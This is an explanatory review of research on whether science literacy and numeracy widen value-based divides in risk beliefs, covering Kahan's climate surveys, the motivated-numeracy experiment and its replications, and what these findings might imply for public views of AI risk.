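# Do science literacy and trust in science polarize beliefs about AI risk?

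## The climate finding and how to read it

In a 2010 survey of American adults, the respondents who did best on tests of science and arithmetic disagreed most about climate change, and their disagreement followed their social values. Most of us would expect people who understand the evidence to be closer to each other, and to the experts, than people who do not. The survey gives a reason to doubt that this holds for the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Research on public opinion about those risks is young, and whether people who know more science agree more closely about them is still an open question.

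If the same holds for AI, better science education will not by itself bring the public to a common view of the technology's dangers, and it might entrench the disagreement. This is hard to judge from the slogan "more knowledge, more polarization" because it combines climate findings of very different strength. On average, knowledge has almost no effect on concern, while values have a very large one. The survey became famous for finding that the gap between people with different values is wider among the more knowledgeable, but this widening is small. The climate researchers also did not measure trust in scientists, which differs from knowledge of science.

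### Knowledge, skill and worldview

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) reported the survey in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*. Dan Kahan, the lead author, is a professor of law and psychology at Yale. A polling firm surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,540 US adults online.

The researchers measured science literacy, meaning knowledge of basic scientific facts and methods, with eight questions from a US National Science Foundation battery. For example, 62% of respondents correctly answered that electrons are smaller than atoms, and 68% that antibiotics don't work on viruses. The average respondent answered about six of the eight correctly. None of the questions concerns the climate, so a high score indicates a grounding in school physics and biology but doesn't directly measure familiarity with the evidence on warming.

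Numeracy is the ability to understand and use quantitative information. The test consisted of fourteen word problems, some easy and some with a wrong answer that seems right at first. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the respondent has to give the price of the ball. The correct answer is five cents, though ten cents comes to mind first, and 12% of the sample got it right. Only 3% solved the hardest problem, which was about the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram actually has a tumor.

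Because scores on the two tests overlap a good deal, Kahan and colleagues combined them into a single 22-question scale for most of their analysis. This is statistically sensible, but it makes the result harder to apply elsewhere, because readers can't tell from the combined score whether factual knowledge or skill with numbers accounts for more of the reported widening.

The other half of the study concerns values. In this research, a cultural worldview is a person's position on two scales. Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, traces them to Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in a 1982 book that people notice the dangers that fit the social order they favor and overlook the rest. The first scale runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and measures how far a person thinks authority and rewards should follow fixed ranks such as sex, race and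 class. Agreeing that "we have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" moves a respondent toward the hierarchical end. The second runs from individualism, the view that people should fend for themselves, to communitarianism, the view that society should secure everyone's welfare even if that limits personal choice. Agreeing that "the government should stop telling people how to live their lives" moves a respondent toward individualism.

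Each scale had six such statements, and respondents chose one of six levels of agreement with each. Together, the two scores give each respondent a single position. Earlier researchers had used a separate scale for each worldview, so the same person could score as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian. Kahan points out that the theory makes no definite prediction about which risks such a person will fear.

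Two groups with opposite values matter most for industrial and environmental dangers. Hierarchical individualists value commerce and industry, and accepting that industry is ruining the climate invites restrictions on it and condemnation of the people who run it. Egalitarian communitarians already see industry as a source of unfair inequality, so the idea that it is also dangerous appeals to them.

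These groups only partly overlap with the political parties. The average hierarchical individualist in the survey was a slightly conservative independent who leaned Republican, and the average egalitarian communitarian was a slightly liberal independent who leaned Democratic. When Kahan and colleagues repeated their analysis with party and ideology, they found the same widening, though these predicted climate views less well than worldview did.

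### Two explanations of public disagreement

The survey tested two competing accounts. According to the science comprehension thesis, the public misjudges risks because it lacks scientific knowledge and reasoning skill. Climate change is abstract and slow, and the evidence is technical, so people who cannot follow it rely on gut feeling, which responds more readily to threats like terrorism. On this view, concern about climate change should rise with both science literacy and numeracy.

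The cultural cognition thesis holds that people form risk beliefs that fit the values of the groups they identify with. It predicts that egalitarian communitarians will worry about the climate and hierarchical individualists will not.

A gap between worldviews is still compatible with the comprehension thesis, though. People may adopt their group's opinion as a mental shortcut because they cannot assess the evidence themselves. In that case, those who can assess it should need the shortcut less, and the gap should shrink as test scores rise. This is the central prediction the study tests. The cultural cognition thesis, in its basic form, requires only that the gap persist among skilled reasoners. Kahan and colleagues suggested that it might grow because skilled reasoners are better at fitting evidence to their group's position, but they called this interpretation provisional and said experiments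 would have to check it.

### The results

Respondents rated how much risk climate change poses to human health, safety or prosperity, from 0 for no risk to 10 for extreme risk. The average was 5.7. Science literacy had a correlation of -0.05 with this rating, and numeracy had one of -0.09. A correlation runs from -1 to +1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. Both correlations are tiny and negative, while the comprehension thesis implies that they should be positive.

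Worldview made a far greater difference. Hierarchical individualists, respondents in the top half of both scales, gave climate change an average rating of 3.15. Egalitarian communitarians, in the bottom half of both, gave it 7.4. The hierarchical individualists did slightly better on both tests, averaging 6.3 science questions right against 6.0 and 8.0 number problems against 7.5, so ignorance on one side cannot explain the gap.

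Kahan and colleagues then looked at test scores within each group. Egalitarian communitarians with higher combined scores worried a little more about the climate (a correlation of +0.08), while hierarchical individualists with higher combined scores worried a little less (-0.12). The gap between the groups was therefore wider among people with higher scores, although the comprehension thesis predicts that it should be narrower.

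The researchers asked the same question about nuclear power and again found a wider gap between the worldviews among high scorers. Unlike with climate change, higher scorers of both worldviews were less worried than lower scorers, and the difference was larger among hierarchical individualists. So a gap can widen even when knowledge moves both groups in the same direction.

### Main effects and interactions

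A small equation keeps these findings apart:

Risk = b0 + b1·W + b2·S + b3·(W×S)

Risk is the person's rating of the danger. W is worldview, coded +1 for a hierarchical individualist and -1 for an egalitarian communitarian. S is the score for science literacy and numeracy, scaled so that 0 is average, -1 is low and +1 is high. The baseline is b0. The main effects, b1 and b2, are each trait's average link to belief. The interaction, b3, represents a link whose size or sign differs between groups.

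To find the gap between the worldviews at any level of knowledge, put W = -1 and then W = +1 into the equation and subtract. The baseline and the b2 term cancel, and what remains is

Gap = -2·(b1 + b3·S)

If b1 = -0.5 and b3 = -0.1, which are invented values, the gap is -2 × (-0.5 + 0.1) = 0.8 at low knowledge and -2 × (-0.5 - 0.1) = 1.2 at high knowledge, or 50% larger. Amplification refers to this growth in the gap between worldview or party groups as science literacy or numeracy rises. With b0 and b2 both at zero, the predicted ratings, measured from the average, are as follows.

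| | Low knowledge (S = -1) | High knowledge (S = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian communitarian (W = -1) | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Hierarchical individualist (W = +1) | -0.4 | -0.6 |
| Gap between them | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows how a flat average can hide amplification. If the groups are the same size, the rise in one cancels the fall in the other, and an analyst who looks only at the whole population will report that knowledge is unrelated to concern.

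If b2 is -0.3 and the other coefficients stay the same, egalitarian communitarians go from +0.7 at low knowledge to +0.3 at high knowledge, and hierarchical individualists go from -0.1 to -0.9. Both groups are less worried at high knowledge, but the gap between them still grows from 0.8 to 1.2. Views on nuclear power followed this pattern. The main effect of knowledge therefore doesn't show whether the gap widens or narrows as knowledge rises.

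Kahan and colleagues fitted an equation of this form with separate terms for the two worldview scales. Their coefficients imply that the gap on climate change between typical members of the two groups grows from about 4.7 points on the 0-to-10 scale at low knowledge scores to about 5.6 at high scores. For nuclear power, it grows from roughly 1.5 points to 2.6. Both gaps grow by about one point, but this adds only about a fifth to the climate gap because that gap is already large at low scores.

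Real data can show as little overall difference as the invented table. When a reporter asked for a simpler version of the 2012 result, the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, calculated that the less worried respondents had answered an average of 12.6 of the 22 questions correctly and the more worried ones 12.3. Yale's press office based its headline on the overall result, *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy*. That is fair enough for the public as a whole, but false for each cultural group taken separately.

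*Climate Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* reports a starker contrast in a later survey. In 2014, Kahan gave a national sample an 18-question test of science comprehension and asked whether human activity is the main cause of global warming. Across the whole sample, the chance that a person would say yes stayed close to 50% at both low and high scores. But at an average score, a liberal Democrat had an 80% chance of saying yes and a conservative Republican 20%, a gap of 60 points. One standard deviation above the average, a score that about one person in six reaches, the chances were 90% and 15%, a gap of 75 points.

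### How much weight the finding can bear

The 2012 survey was observational and compared different people at one moment, so it cannot show how taking a physics course would affect a particular hierarchical individualist's opinions. People with high scores also tend to differ from people with low scores in other ways. They may have had more schooling or follow politics more closely, and people who follow politics closely know better what their side is supposed to think about the climate. Any of these differences could widen the gap between the groups even if science literacy itself had no effect. Kahan's group, the Cultural Cognition Project, denies that science literacy or numeracy causes the conflict. It blames antagonistic meanings, its term for what happens when a factual position becomes a badge of one group against another. *Polarized climate change beliefs* (2022), a national study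 in *American Psychologist*, supports this caution. It found the same correlation between literacy and polarization but no evidence that literacy drives biased reasoning.

The effects are also small. A correlation of -0.12 means that test scores account for between 1 and 2% of the variation in concern among hierarchical individualists, and +0.08 means less than 1% among egalitarian communitarians. When Kahan and colleagues added the interaction terms to their climate model, the share of variation it explained rose from 30% to 31%. Nearly all of the 30% came from worldview. The statistical evidence for the interaction is also fairly weak. Only one of the two interaction terms for climate was significant alone, and the joint test gives a p-value of about 0.045, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. If this were the only survey to show the pattern, it would be reasonable to wait for another.

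Other research has also found that the partisan gap widens with science knowledge, at least in the United States. Pew Research Center's *How much does science knowledge influence people's views on climate change* (2017) found that knowledge was associated with greater expectations of harm among Democrats but not among Republicans. Carter (2017), in *Unlike Democrats, Republicans' beliefs do not change significantly*, charted Pew's figures for one of the harms on its list. Among Democrats, 33% of those with little science knowledge thought the harm very likely, compared with 75% of those with a lot. The Republican figures were 26% and 27%. The partisan gap therefore grew from 7 points among people with little knowledge to 48 among those with a lot, a much larger increase than any in the 2012 data. Pew Research Center still judges the effects of knowledge modest and inconsistent compared with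 those of party and ideology.

Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, surveyed two American samples using a broader measure of how analytically people think. Among Democrats, belief in global warming rose with the measure in both samples (correlations of 0.30 and 0.40). Among Republicans, it was flat in the first sample (-0.04) and fell in the second (-0.16). The gap between the parties therefore widened in both samples, but the two sides moved in opposite directions only in the second. On nuclear power, the parties did not move apart in that way in either sample.

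*Numeracy Predicts Accurate Climate Change Knowledge and Beliefs*, by Cho, reports contrary evidence. In US samples of 305 and 537 people, numerate people were about four times as likely as less numerate people to have accurate knowledge and beliefs about the climate, and there was no sign that numeracy pushed people with different worldviews further apart. Cho, Cokely and colleagues published the work in 2024 as *Numeracy does not polarize climate change judgments*. They object that earlier studies left out what people know about the climate in particular, which predicted beliefs far better than worldview did in Cho's data. This objection is serious, since a general science test is a poor measure of that knowledge. The lack of an interaction between numeracy and worldview is less telling. Kahan and colleagues had recruited a large sample because interactions of this kind are usually small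 and modest surveys tend to miss them, and Cho's samples were a fifth and a third the size of theirs.

Kotz, Giese and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, analyzed answers from 18,995 citizens and politicians in eight countries outside the United States. As in America, people on the right believed less in human-caused climate change than people on the left, but the divide was no wider among those with a university education. The sample was too large for its size to explain that result. A degree is a crude proxy for science literacy, and the analysis only compared people who had a university education with those who didn't. Even so, the result makes it risky to treat amplification as a general law of how educated people think. Amplification may depend on the measure, or on something about American politics.

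The 2012 survey did not measure trust in scientists. A respondent who answered all 22 test questions correctly could still believe that climate researchers exaggerate for grant money, and one who missed most of them could readily believe the researchers. Kahan and colleagues themselves list trust in communicators among the influences on public opinion that their theory does not rule out.

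## Why better reasoning might widen a divide

Surveys can show that the gap between groups is wider among people who know more, but not why. Kahan's explanation is identity-protective cognition, in which people use reasoning to defend beliefs that mark them as members of their group. If he is right, reasoning skill helps widen the gap, and it should do so on any issue where beliefs mark group membership. His critics think that skilled reasoners may instead start from different beliefs. The best-known experiment on the question has also replicated poorly.

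### From group membership to biased reasoning

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) begin their argument in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* with a factual question whose answer has become a sign of which side a person is on. Such questions are rare. Americans do not split into camps over whether antibiotics work on bacterial infections, and on most questions like that one, people at every level of science comprehension end up close to the evidence. Human-caused warming is different, because you can guess a good deal about a person's politics from their opinion on it.

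One person's vote, purchases and arguments are too small to change the climate or climate policy, so someone with mistaken views about warming faces no more danger from it than someone with correct ones. But a person who breaks with friends, neighbors or colleagues on such a question may lose their trust, and sometimes business or a job as well. Holding the group's view therefore serves the individual's interests whether or not the view is true. Kahan and colleagues call this rational in that narrow sense, though they do not suppose that people work it out consciously. The collective result is disastrous, because a country in which everyone reasons this way will be slow to agree on the facts it needs to protect itself.

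Anyone can find out what their own side thinks, but skill matters when the evidence is hard to read. Someone who is good with numbers can find support for their group's position in data that less numerate people would misunderstand. Skilled people face the same social pressure to agree with their group as everyone else, but they are better able to justify doing so. Kahan and colleagues therefore expect them to be more divided than less skilled people.

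This last step is the least certain. The incentives give people a reason to hold their group's view, but people who reason well might not use that ability selectively. They might read a table of data correctly out of habit, even when they dislike the answer. Kahan and colleagues ran an experiment to test this step.

### The skin-cream and gun-control experiment

In the spring of 2013, 1,111 American adults took a nine-question numeracy test online and looked at the results of one invented study. Some participants read about a trial of a new cream for skin rashes. Others read about a comparison between cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and cities that had not. The numbers were the same in both cases. This is one of the skin-cream versions:

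| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. Most people answer such questions with one of two shortcuts, both of which make the cream seem to work. They compare the numbers in the top row, where 223 patients improved and 75 got worse, or those in the first column, where 223 improved with the cream and 107 without it.

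Both shortcuts fail. Reading across the top row leaves out the patients who went without the cream, and many of them improved too. Reading down the column ignores the fact that more than twice as many patients used the cream as did not. The sound comparison is between rates of improvement:

With the cream: 223 / (223 + 75) = 223 / 298 = 74.8%

Without the cream: 107 / (107 + 21) = 107 / 128 = 83.6%

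Patients were more likely to improve without the cream, so the correct answer is that users did worse.

In another version, the researchers swapped the two column headings and left the numbers alone. In this version, 25.2% of users improve, compared with 16.4% of non-users, so the cream helps, although both shortcuts suggest that it does harm. The two gun-control tables worked the same way, with falling and rising crime in place of better and worse rashes. Each participant saw one of the four tables, chosen at random.

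Suppose a liberal Democrat who favors gun control sees numbers that, read correctly, show that bans reduce crime. The shortcuts suggest that bans increase it. She dislikes that answer, so she has a reason to look again, and if she is numerate she will find the mistake. When the numbers actually show that bans increase crime, the shortcuts suggest that bans reduce it. That is the answer she wants, so she can stop there. A conservative Republican is in the opposite position. If people check only the answers they dislike, numeracy will help them only when the correct answer favors their own side.

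Most participants (59%) got the task wrong. When the table was about skin cream, party made no difference, but more numerate participants were much more likely to read it correctly. Among the top tenth on the numeracy test, 75% read the skin cream table correctly, but only 57% read the gun control table correctly.

Kahan and colleagues then compared participants who had answered seven numeracy questions correctly with those who had answered three. When the correct answer suited their politics, highly numerate liberal Democrats were 32 percentage points more likely to find it than less numerate ones, and highly numerate conservative Republicans were 21 points more likely. When the correct answer went against their politics, these advantages shrank to 11 and 3 points, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap between partisans whose politics the correct answer suited and those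 whose politics it did not therefore grew from 25 points at low numeracy to 45 points at high numeracy.

When the correct answer was welcome, the more numerate participants did better than the less numerate, so participants were not just picking their side's answer without looking at the numbers. But the estimated widening of 20 points has a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could be as low as 4 or as high as 36.

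Kahan and colleagues did not expect to find that people of average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed that bans increased crime. They suggest that many participants, whatever their politics, already expected a ban to fail. This explanation relies on prior beliefs rather than group loyalty, and critics later asked whether prior beliefs could also explain the main result.

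### What happened when others repeated it

Early attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results. Ballarini and Sloman, who were testing a way to reduce bias, reported in 2017 that they had failed to reproduce the effect, though a guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project's website disputed this. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) lists four studies that had reproduced the finding in some form. Kahan and Peters ran one of these themselves, with 1,596 participants, and an Australian team ran another, about climate change, with 504.

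Connor and colleagues then ran the experiment in Europe, using an invented study of whether stricter border checks reduce radicalization among immigrants. Their 746 participants were mostly British, and the researchers measured values with the same two worldview scales that Kahan uses for climate change. Participants again read the table better when it fitted their values, but the more numerate showed no sign of greater bias. This is weak evidence against the idea that better reasoning widens the divide. The researchers could not afford the 1,600 participants they had planned for, and every participant had first spent ten minutes researching the topic online, which might have changed how they approached the table. The numeracy test was also too easy to distinguish good reasoners from very good ones, with an average score above five out of seven.

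Sample size was less of a problem in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), which had 3,000 participants. The researchers also registered their analysis in advance, so they could not choose a method after seeing the data. They found no general interaction between ideology and numeracy, according to *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024).

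Kahan and Peters responded to such failures by arguing that the effect would show up only in large samples that represent ordinary Americans, and that many of the failed replications had used small groups of easily recruited volunteers. To address this objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, recruited 2,355 adults from a panel that represents the US population. One of the original authors had confirmed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. They kept the original numbers in the table and used five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

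Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped about equally whether the answer was welcome or unwelcome, with coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110. If Kahan and colleagues were right, the interaction between numeracy and politics should have been large, but it was 0.002. On gun control, the original topic, political bias was 19 points among less numerate participants and about 2 points among the more numerate, the opposite of the original pattern, although this difference could be due to chance. Only the data on taxes resembled the original result, and that resemblance could also be due to chance.

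*Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in the United Kingdom with 974 and 1,004 people. Participants read a table of invented results on whether German towns with more generous rules on Muslim prayer rooms saw more or less support for Islamic extremism. The researchers compared people who scored high and low on right-wing authoritarianism, a scale that covers conservatism, traditional values and support for strong authority. In the second experiment, 64% of high scorers read the table correctly when it showed that generous rules increased support for extremism, but only 31% did when it showed the opposite. Low scorers tended to show the reverse bias. Again the bias did not grow with numeracy, but each experiment had only about 320 people at the two ends of the scale, too few to rule out a modest effect.

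They also tested a remedy by showing participants the same table again with the percentages filled in. Accuracy among high scorers was then 64% and 62%, and the bias had almost disappeared. Practice may explain some of this, because no group saw the table twice without the percentages. Still, the result suggests that people rely on their politics mainly when the evidence is hard to interpret, and will accept an unwelcome answer when it is clear.

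Stagnaro and colleagues count one successful replication by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. The finding that people read data better when the correct answer suits them has held up well, but the claim that numerate people are more biased has not. Numerate people were not less biased either. Across the five topics together, the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers was the same size at every level of numeracy. In the earlier equation, politics and numeracy each have a main effect, and the interaction is close to zero.

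A smaller part of the original finding has also held up. In the second British experiment, highly numerate people got 85% of the skin-cream problems right but only 75% of the prayer-room problems, while less numerate people did about equally badly on both. So a political topic seems to make skilled people less accurate. This may be only because their scores had more room to fall, since less numerate people were already doing worse than chance.

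The climate surveys still show a wider gap between American groups among people who score well, but these failed replications remove the main experimental support for Kahan's explanation of why it widens. None of the replications used AI as its topic, though at least one other experiment has examined how people read data on AI performance.

### Prior beliefs as a rival explanation

Liberals and conservatives have different loyalties, but they also hold different beliefs about the facts, which they have picked up from different newspapers, friends and experts. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, point out that experiments like Kahan's often fail to separate the effects of loyalty from those of prior beliefs. When a conservative rejects evidence that gun control works, she may be protecting her place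 in the group or judging the evidence against what she has already heard about guns.

An invented example shows how skill could widen a gap with no such motive at work. Ann and Bob read a study which reports that gun bans increase crime. Beforehand, Ann thinks it 90% likely that bans reduce crime, and Bob thinks it 10% likely. Both give the study an even chance of being sound. To keep things simple, suppose that bans must either reduce or increase crime, that a sound study always reports the truth, and that an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives the chance that the study is sound, given what it reports:

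Ann: (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.30 = 17%

Bob: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 = 64%

Ann now suspects that the study is flawed, while Bob trusts it more than before. Neither cares what their friends think, yet these two careful readers end up 47 points apart on how likely the study is to be sound. Two careless readers with Ann's and Bob's opinions about guns, who never ask how the result fits with what they already believe, would both still give the study a 50% chance of being sound.

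Trusted sources can also widen the divide. People who follow an issue closely take in more of what their preferred sources report, so those who prefer different sources may disagree more even before any new study appears. A survey would then find the widest gap among the best informed, just as it would if they were defending their identities.

A prior belief can affect how carefully someone checks a table, even when the task is only to say what the numbers show. If you add up a restaurant bill for two coffees and get $900, you will add it up again. In the same way, a participant who expects gun bans to work has a reason to check again when a table seems to show that they fail, and only a numerate participant will gain much from doing so. This produces the original pattern without any wish to stay on good terms with a group. Gustafsson and colleagues point out that the table task seems to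 leave less room for prior beliefs, and they consider the biased answers irrational wherever the bias comes from. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* also examines how the effect is supposed to arise, and questions whether it supports Kahan's thesis.

The simplest way to tell the two explanations apart is to ask people what they believe before they see the data, as Stagnaro and colleagues did. Even after the researchers accounted for prior beliefs, participants were about 8 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics. They were another 6 points more likely to be right when it matched their prior beliefs. Neither effect grew with numeracy. These results favor some role for identity, and they are more convincing because two of the three researchers had helped propose the rival explanation. They aren't conclusive, because a person's stated position on a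 topic is only a rough measure of everything they believe about it, and their party may reflect some of the beliefs the question misses.

If prior beliefs are responsible, the same pattern should appear even on topics with no political meaning, such as skin cream. Yu and Opfer tested this by asking 1,000 American adults for their opinions before showing them data on skin cream and guns. Numeracy magnified the effect of prior opinion for both topics, but it did not magnify the effect of political outlook. Participants' political outlook was only weakly correlated with their beliefs about gun control (0.24), so the study included many people whose beliefs did not match their party's.

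There are reasons for caution about this apparently strong support for the prior-belief account. Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis, and Stagnaro and colleagues found no such interaction in a larger and more representative sample. The skin-cream results are also the reverse of what either explanation predicts. On average, participants read the table correctly 37% of the time when it agreed with their opinion and 61% of the time when it did not.

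Researchers could also try to change the motive while leaving beliefs alone, for example by paying people for correct answers. But if the bias shrank, the payment might only have made people check more carefully, which would also reduce a bias from prior beliefs. Or researchers could invent a fact about which nobody has an opinion and tell each participant that a randomly chosen party accepts it. Prior beliefs about the fact could not then explain a partisan response. But a party's endorsement is evidence to someone who trusts that party, so prior trust could still explain the response. Gustafsson and colleagues add that people may have acquired their prior beliefs through motivated reasoning, by choosing news that pleases them. An experiment that observes people at one moment cannot rule this out.

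The two explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If people are protecting their identities, those who know more should polarize only once a view of AI's dangers has come to show which side someone is on. If prior beliefs are responsible, people who know more could polarize even without that link, as long as they have been learning about AI from sources that disagree with each other.

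### What a survey answer measures

Both explanations assume that survey answers show what people think is true, but Kahan argues that answers to some questions mostly show who people are. His first example is a standard science quiz question about whether human beings developed from earlier species of animals. Among people with average scores on his test of science comprehension, about 80% of the less religious answer correctly, compared with about 30% of the more religious. More religious people with higher scores are no more likely to answer correctly. Even in the top 1% on the test, their chance is only about 23%.

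A religious person who answers a question about evolution incorrectly may well know what biology teaches. When the question begins "according to the theory of evolution", the gap in scores between religious and nonreligious people disappears. This wording lets a religious person show knowledge of the theory without endorsing it.

Kahan thinks the usual questions about global warming have the same defect. In his 2014 survey, the correlation between people's political outlook and how dangerous they thought warming was had a magnitude of 0.65, while party and ideology were correlated with each other at 0.64. The climate question therefore measured people's politics about as well as a question about politics did.

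To measure knowledge separately, he wrote a climate quiz. Most of the questions asked what climate scientists believe, so a skeptic could answer correctly without agreeing with them. He also balanced the correct answers so that nobody could do well just by being consistently alarmed or consistently unconcerned. For instance, scientists expect warming to flood many coastal regions, but they don't expect it to cause more skin cancer. The hardest question asked whether, according to climate scientists, sea levels would rise if the North Pole icecap melted. The correct answer is no, because that ice is already floating. Someone with an average score on the quiz had less than a 10% chance of getting this right.

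People who accepted human-caused warming did no better on the quiz than people who rejected it. Scores rose with general science comprehension equally on the left and the right. But on the ordinary belief question, the same people were further apart the more science they understood. Kahan concludes that Americans of different politics disagree very little about what scientists know.

Most participants on both the left and the right attributed almost any alarming claim to climate scientists, including the false one about skin cancer. They agreed that scientists are worried, but they often got the details wrong. This result bears on Cho and colleagues' objection that earlier studies ignored knowledge of the climate in particular. Kahan measured that knowledge and found that it did not predict belief, perhaps because participants earned no credit on his quiz for simply agreeing with everything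 that sounded dangerous.

A researcher could write similar pairs of questions about AI, asking people whether a particular danger is real and whether most AI researchers think it is. The second question has a correct answer only if someone has established what AI researchers think, and it would work best on points where they largely agree.

Even a well-made pair of questions, one about what climate scientists believe and one about what the respondent believes, can't show why the two answers differ. A conservative may know that climate scientists blame human activity for warming and say that she does not believe it herself. Kahan would take her denial as an expression of identity, though she may also mean it, because she thinks the scientists are wrong or dishonest. Kahan thought this unlikely, since earlier surveys had found that people on both sides believe scientists agree with them. But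 his own quiz showed that many people on the right know scientists see warming as a danger, and he did not ask them whether they trusted those scientists.

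## Why some risks divide the public and others do not

Kahan expects science knowledge to amplify division only where an issue has acquired antagonistic meaning and positions on it have become badges of group membership. On other issues, he expects the people who know the most science to agree more than everyone else does, and to be closer to the best evidence. Popular accounts of the climate finding tend to leave out this condition, but the theory's prediction for AI depends on whether AI meets it.

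### How people usually come to agree

Everyone relies on far more science than they could check. Someone with no idea how an antibiotic works still takes the pills her doctor prescribes. Kahan (2015), in *What is the “science of science communication”?*, argues that people manage this by learning to recognize who knows what. They do it best among people who share their outlook, because they spend most of their time with such people and can more easily tell when one of them is bluffing. Different cultural groups still normally end up believing the same things about science, because every large group includes plenty of people who understand it, and a group that kept misleading its members about serious dangers would not last long.

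The Cultural Cognition Project expects people with high science literacy to be especially good at judging risks. Some of them can follow the evidence themselves, but mostly they are better at telling who the real experts are. Relying on friends' judgment usually works, but it leads people astray once a position becomes a sign of group membership, because those friends are then defending their side.

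Kahan, in *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance*, compares the vaccines for hepatitis B and the human papillomavirus (HPV). Both viruses can spread through sex, and the American Academy of Pediatrics endorsed vaccinating adolescents against both. US states readily added the hepatitis B vaccine to the vaccines that schools require but have persistently resisted adding the HPV vaccine, which set off a public fight about teenage girls and sex. Kahan sees no sign that pediatricians explained one vaccine more clearly than the other.

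He accuses researchers of "ignoring the denominator", meaning that they study the few issues that divide the public and forget the many that could have but did not. For example, the public understands medical X-rays no better than climate change but does not fight about them, which counts against poor science education as the explanation for the climate conflict.

Kahan's 2014 survey of 1,800 people covered eight risks besides global warming. Private gun ownership and fracking, which extracts gas by fracturing rock underground, also split left from right. Their correlations with political outlook had magnitudes of 0.55 and 0.50, not far below the figure for warming. For the other six risks, the magnitude never exceeded 0.11. These were genetically modified food, artificial food colorings, artificial sweeteners, radio waves from cell phones, magnetic fields from power lines, and nanotechnology,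 which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules.

Some of these six risks could easily have become controversial. Environmental activists warned about nanotechnology for more than a decade, while about 2,000 consumer products that use it came onto the market. A popular book had already described a doomsday in which it turns the world into "grey goo". Yet more than three-quarters of Americans still say they know little or nothing about it. Campaigners for labels on genetically modified food spent $25 million on ballot measures in Oregon, Washington and California, all liberal states, and lost in each. Fewer than half of Americans realize that such food is on sale.

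A low correlation between political outlook and perceived risk shows that left and right agree, but both could be wrong. These cases also don't explain why some campaigns succeed in turning a risk into a marker of group identity and others fail. Kahan attributes the difference partly to chance and partly to people who benefit from provoking conflict.

### Where the gap grows with knowledge

In 2013, the Cultural Cognition Project surveyed a national sample of 2,000 people about several risks that divide the public. On climate change and fracking, the widest split was between egalitarian communitarians and hierarchical individualists. At higher levels of science literacy, egalitarian communitarians were more worried and hierarchical individualists were less worried.

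The survey also covered the legalization of marijuana and of prostitution. These issues instead divided hierarchical communitarians, who favor both fixed ranks and collective welfare, from egalitarian individualists, who favor neither. People worried and disagreed less about these two risks, but the disagreement again grew with science literacy. On prostitution, the two groups' views seemed to converge among the highest scorers, though Kahan's group did not test whether this was real.

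The 2013 results suggest that amplification is not limited to environmental risks, but they are rough. For each risk, the researchers plotted only the two kinds of people who disagreed most, which makes any divide look as large as possible. All four risks were also contested, so the comparison could not show what happens with an uncontested one.

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, compared both kinds, using six topics from the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a large national survey of American adults. For each topic, they tested whether the gap between liberals and conservatives was wider among people with more general education, more science courses, or higher science literacy. They ran the same tests on the gap between people who called their religion fundamentalist and people who called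 it liberal. With so many tests, some would show an effect by chance, so they counted only results with a p-value below 0.01. The table shows which measures went with a wider gap.

| Topic | Political gap wider with more | Religious gap wider with more |
|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | Education, science courses, science literacy | Education, science literacy |
| The Big Bang | Education, science courses | Education, science courses |
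| Human evolution | Education, science courses, science literacy | Education, science courses |
| Climate change | Science courses, science literacy | None |
| Nanotechnology | None | None |
| Genetically modified food | None | None |

The gap was wider in 16 of the 24 tests on the first four topics, but in none of the 12 tests on nanotechnology and genetically modified food. Climate change fits the theory closely, because it divided people by politics but not by religion, and only the political gap grew.

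Nanotechnology is harder to explain, because fundamentalists were less likely than religious liberals to accept the scientific view of it, yet this gap did not grow significantly with any of the three measures. Drummond and Fischhoff point out that some religious groups had taken positions on nanotechnology but had not publicized them enough for most members, even well-educated ones, to know about them. If they are right, a gap between groups grows with these measures only if people know their own group's position.

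On nanotechnology and genetically modified food, the two less divisive topics, people who knew more science were closer to the scientific view. Each extra correct answer on the science test (maximum score 11) was associated with about 15% higher odds of accepting that view for nanotechnology and about 10% higher odds for genetically modified food, though the food result missed the strict threshold for statistical significance. There was no such link for climate change. These results modestly support Kahan's claim that science-literate people converge on the evidence when nothing else is at stake.

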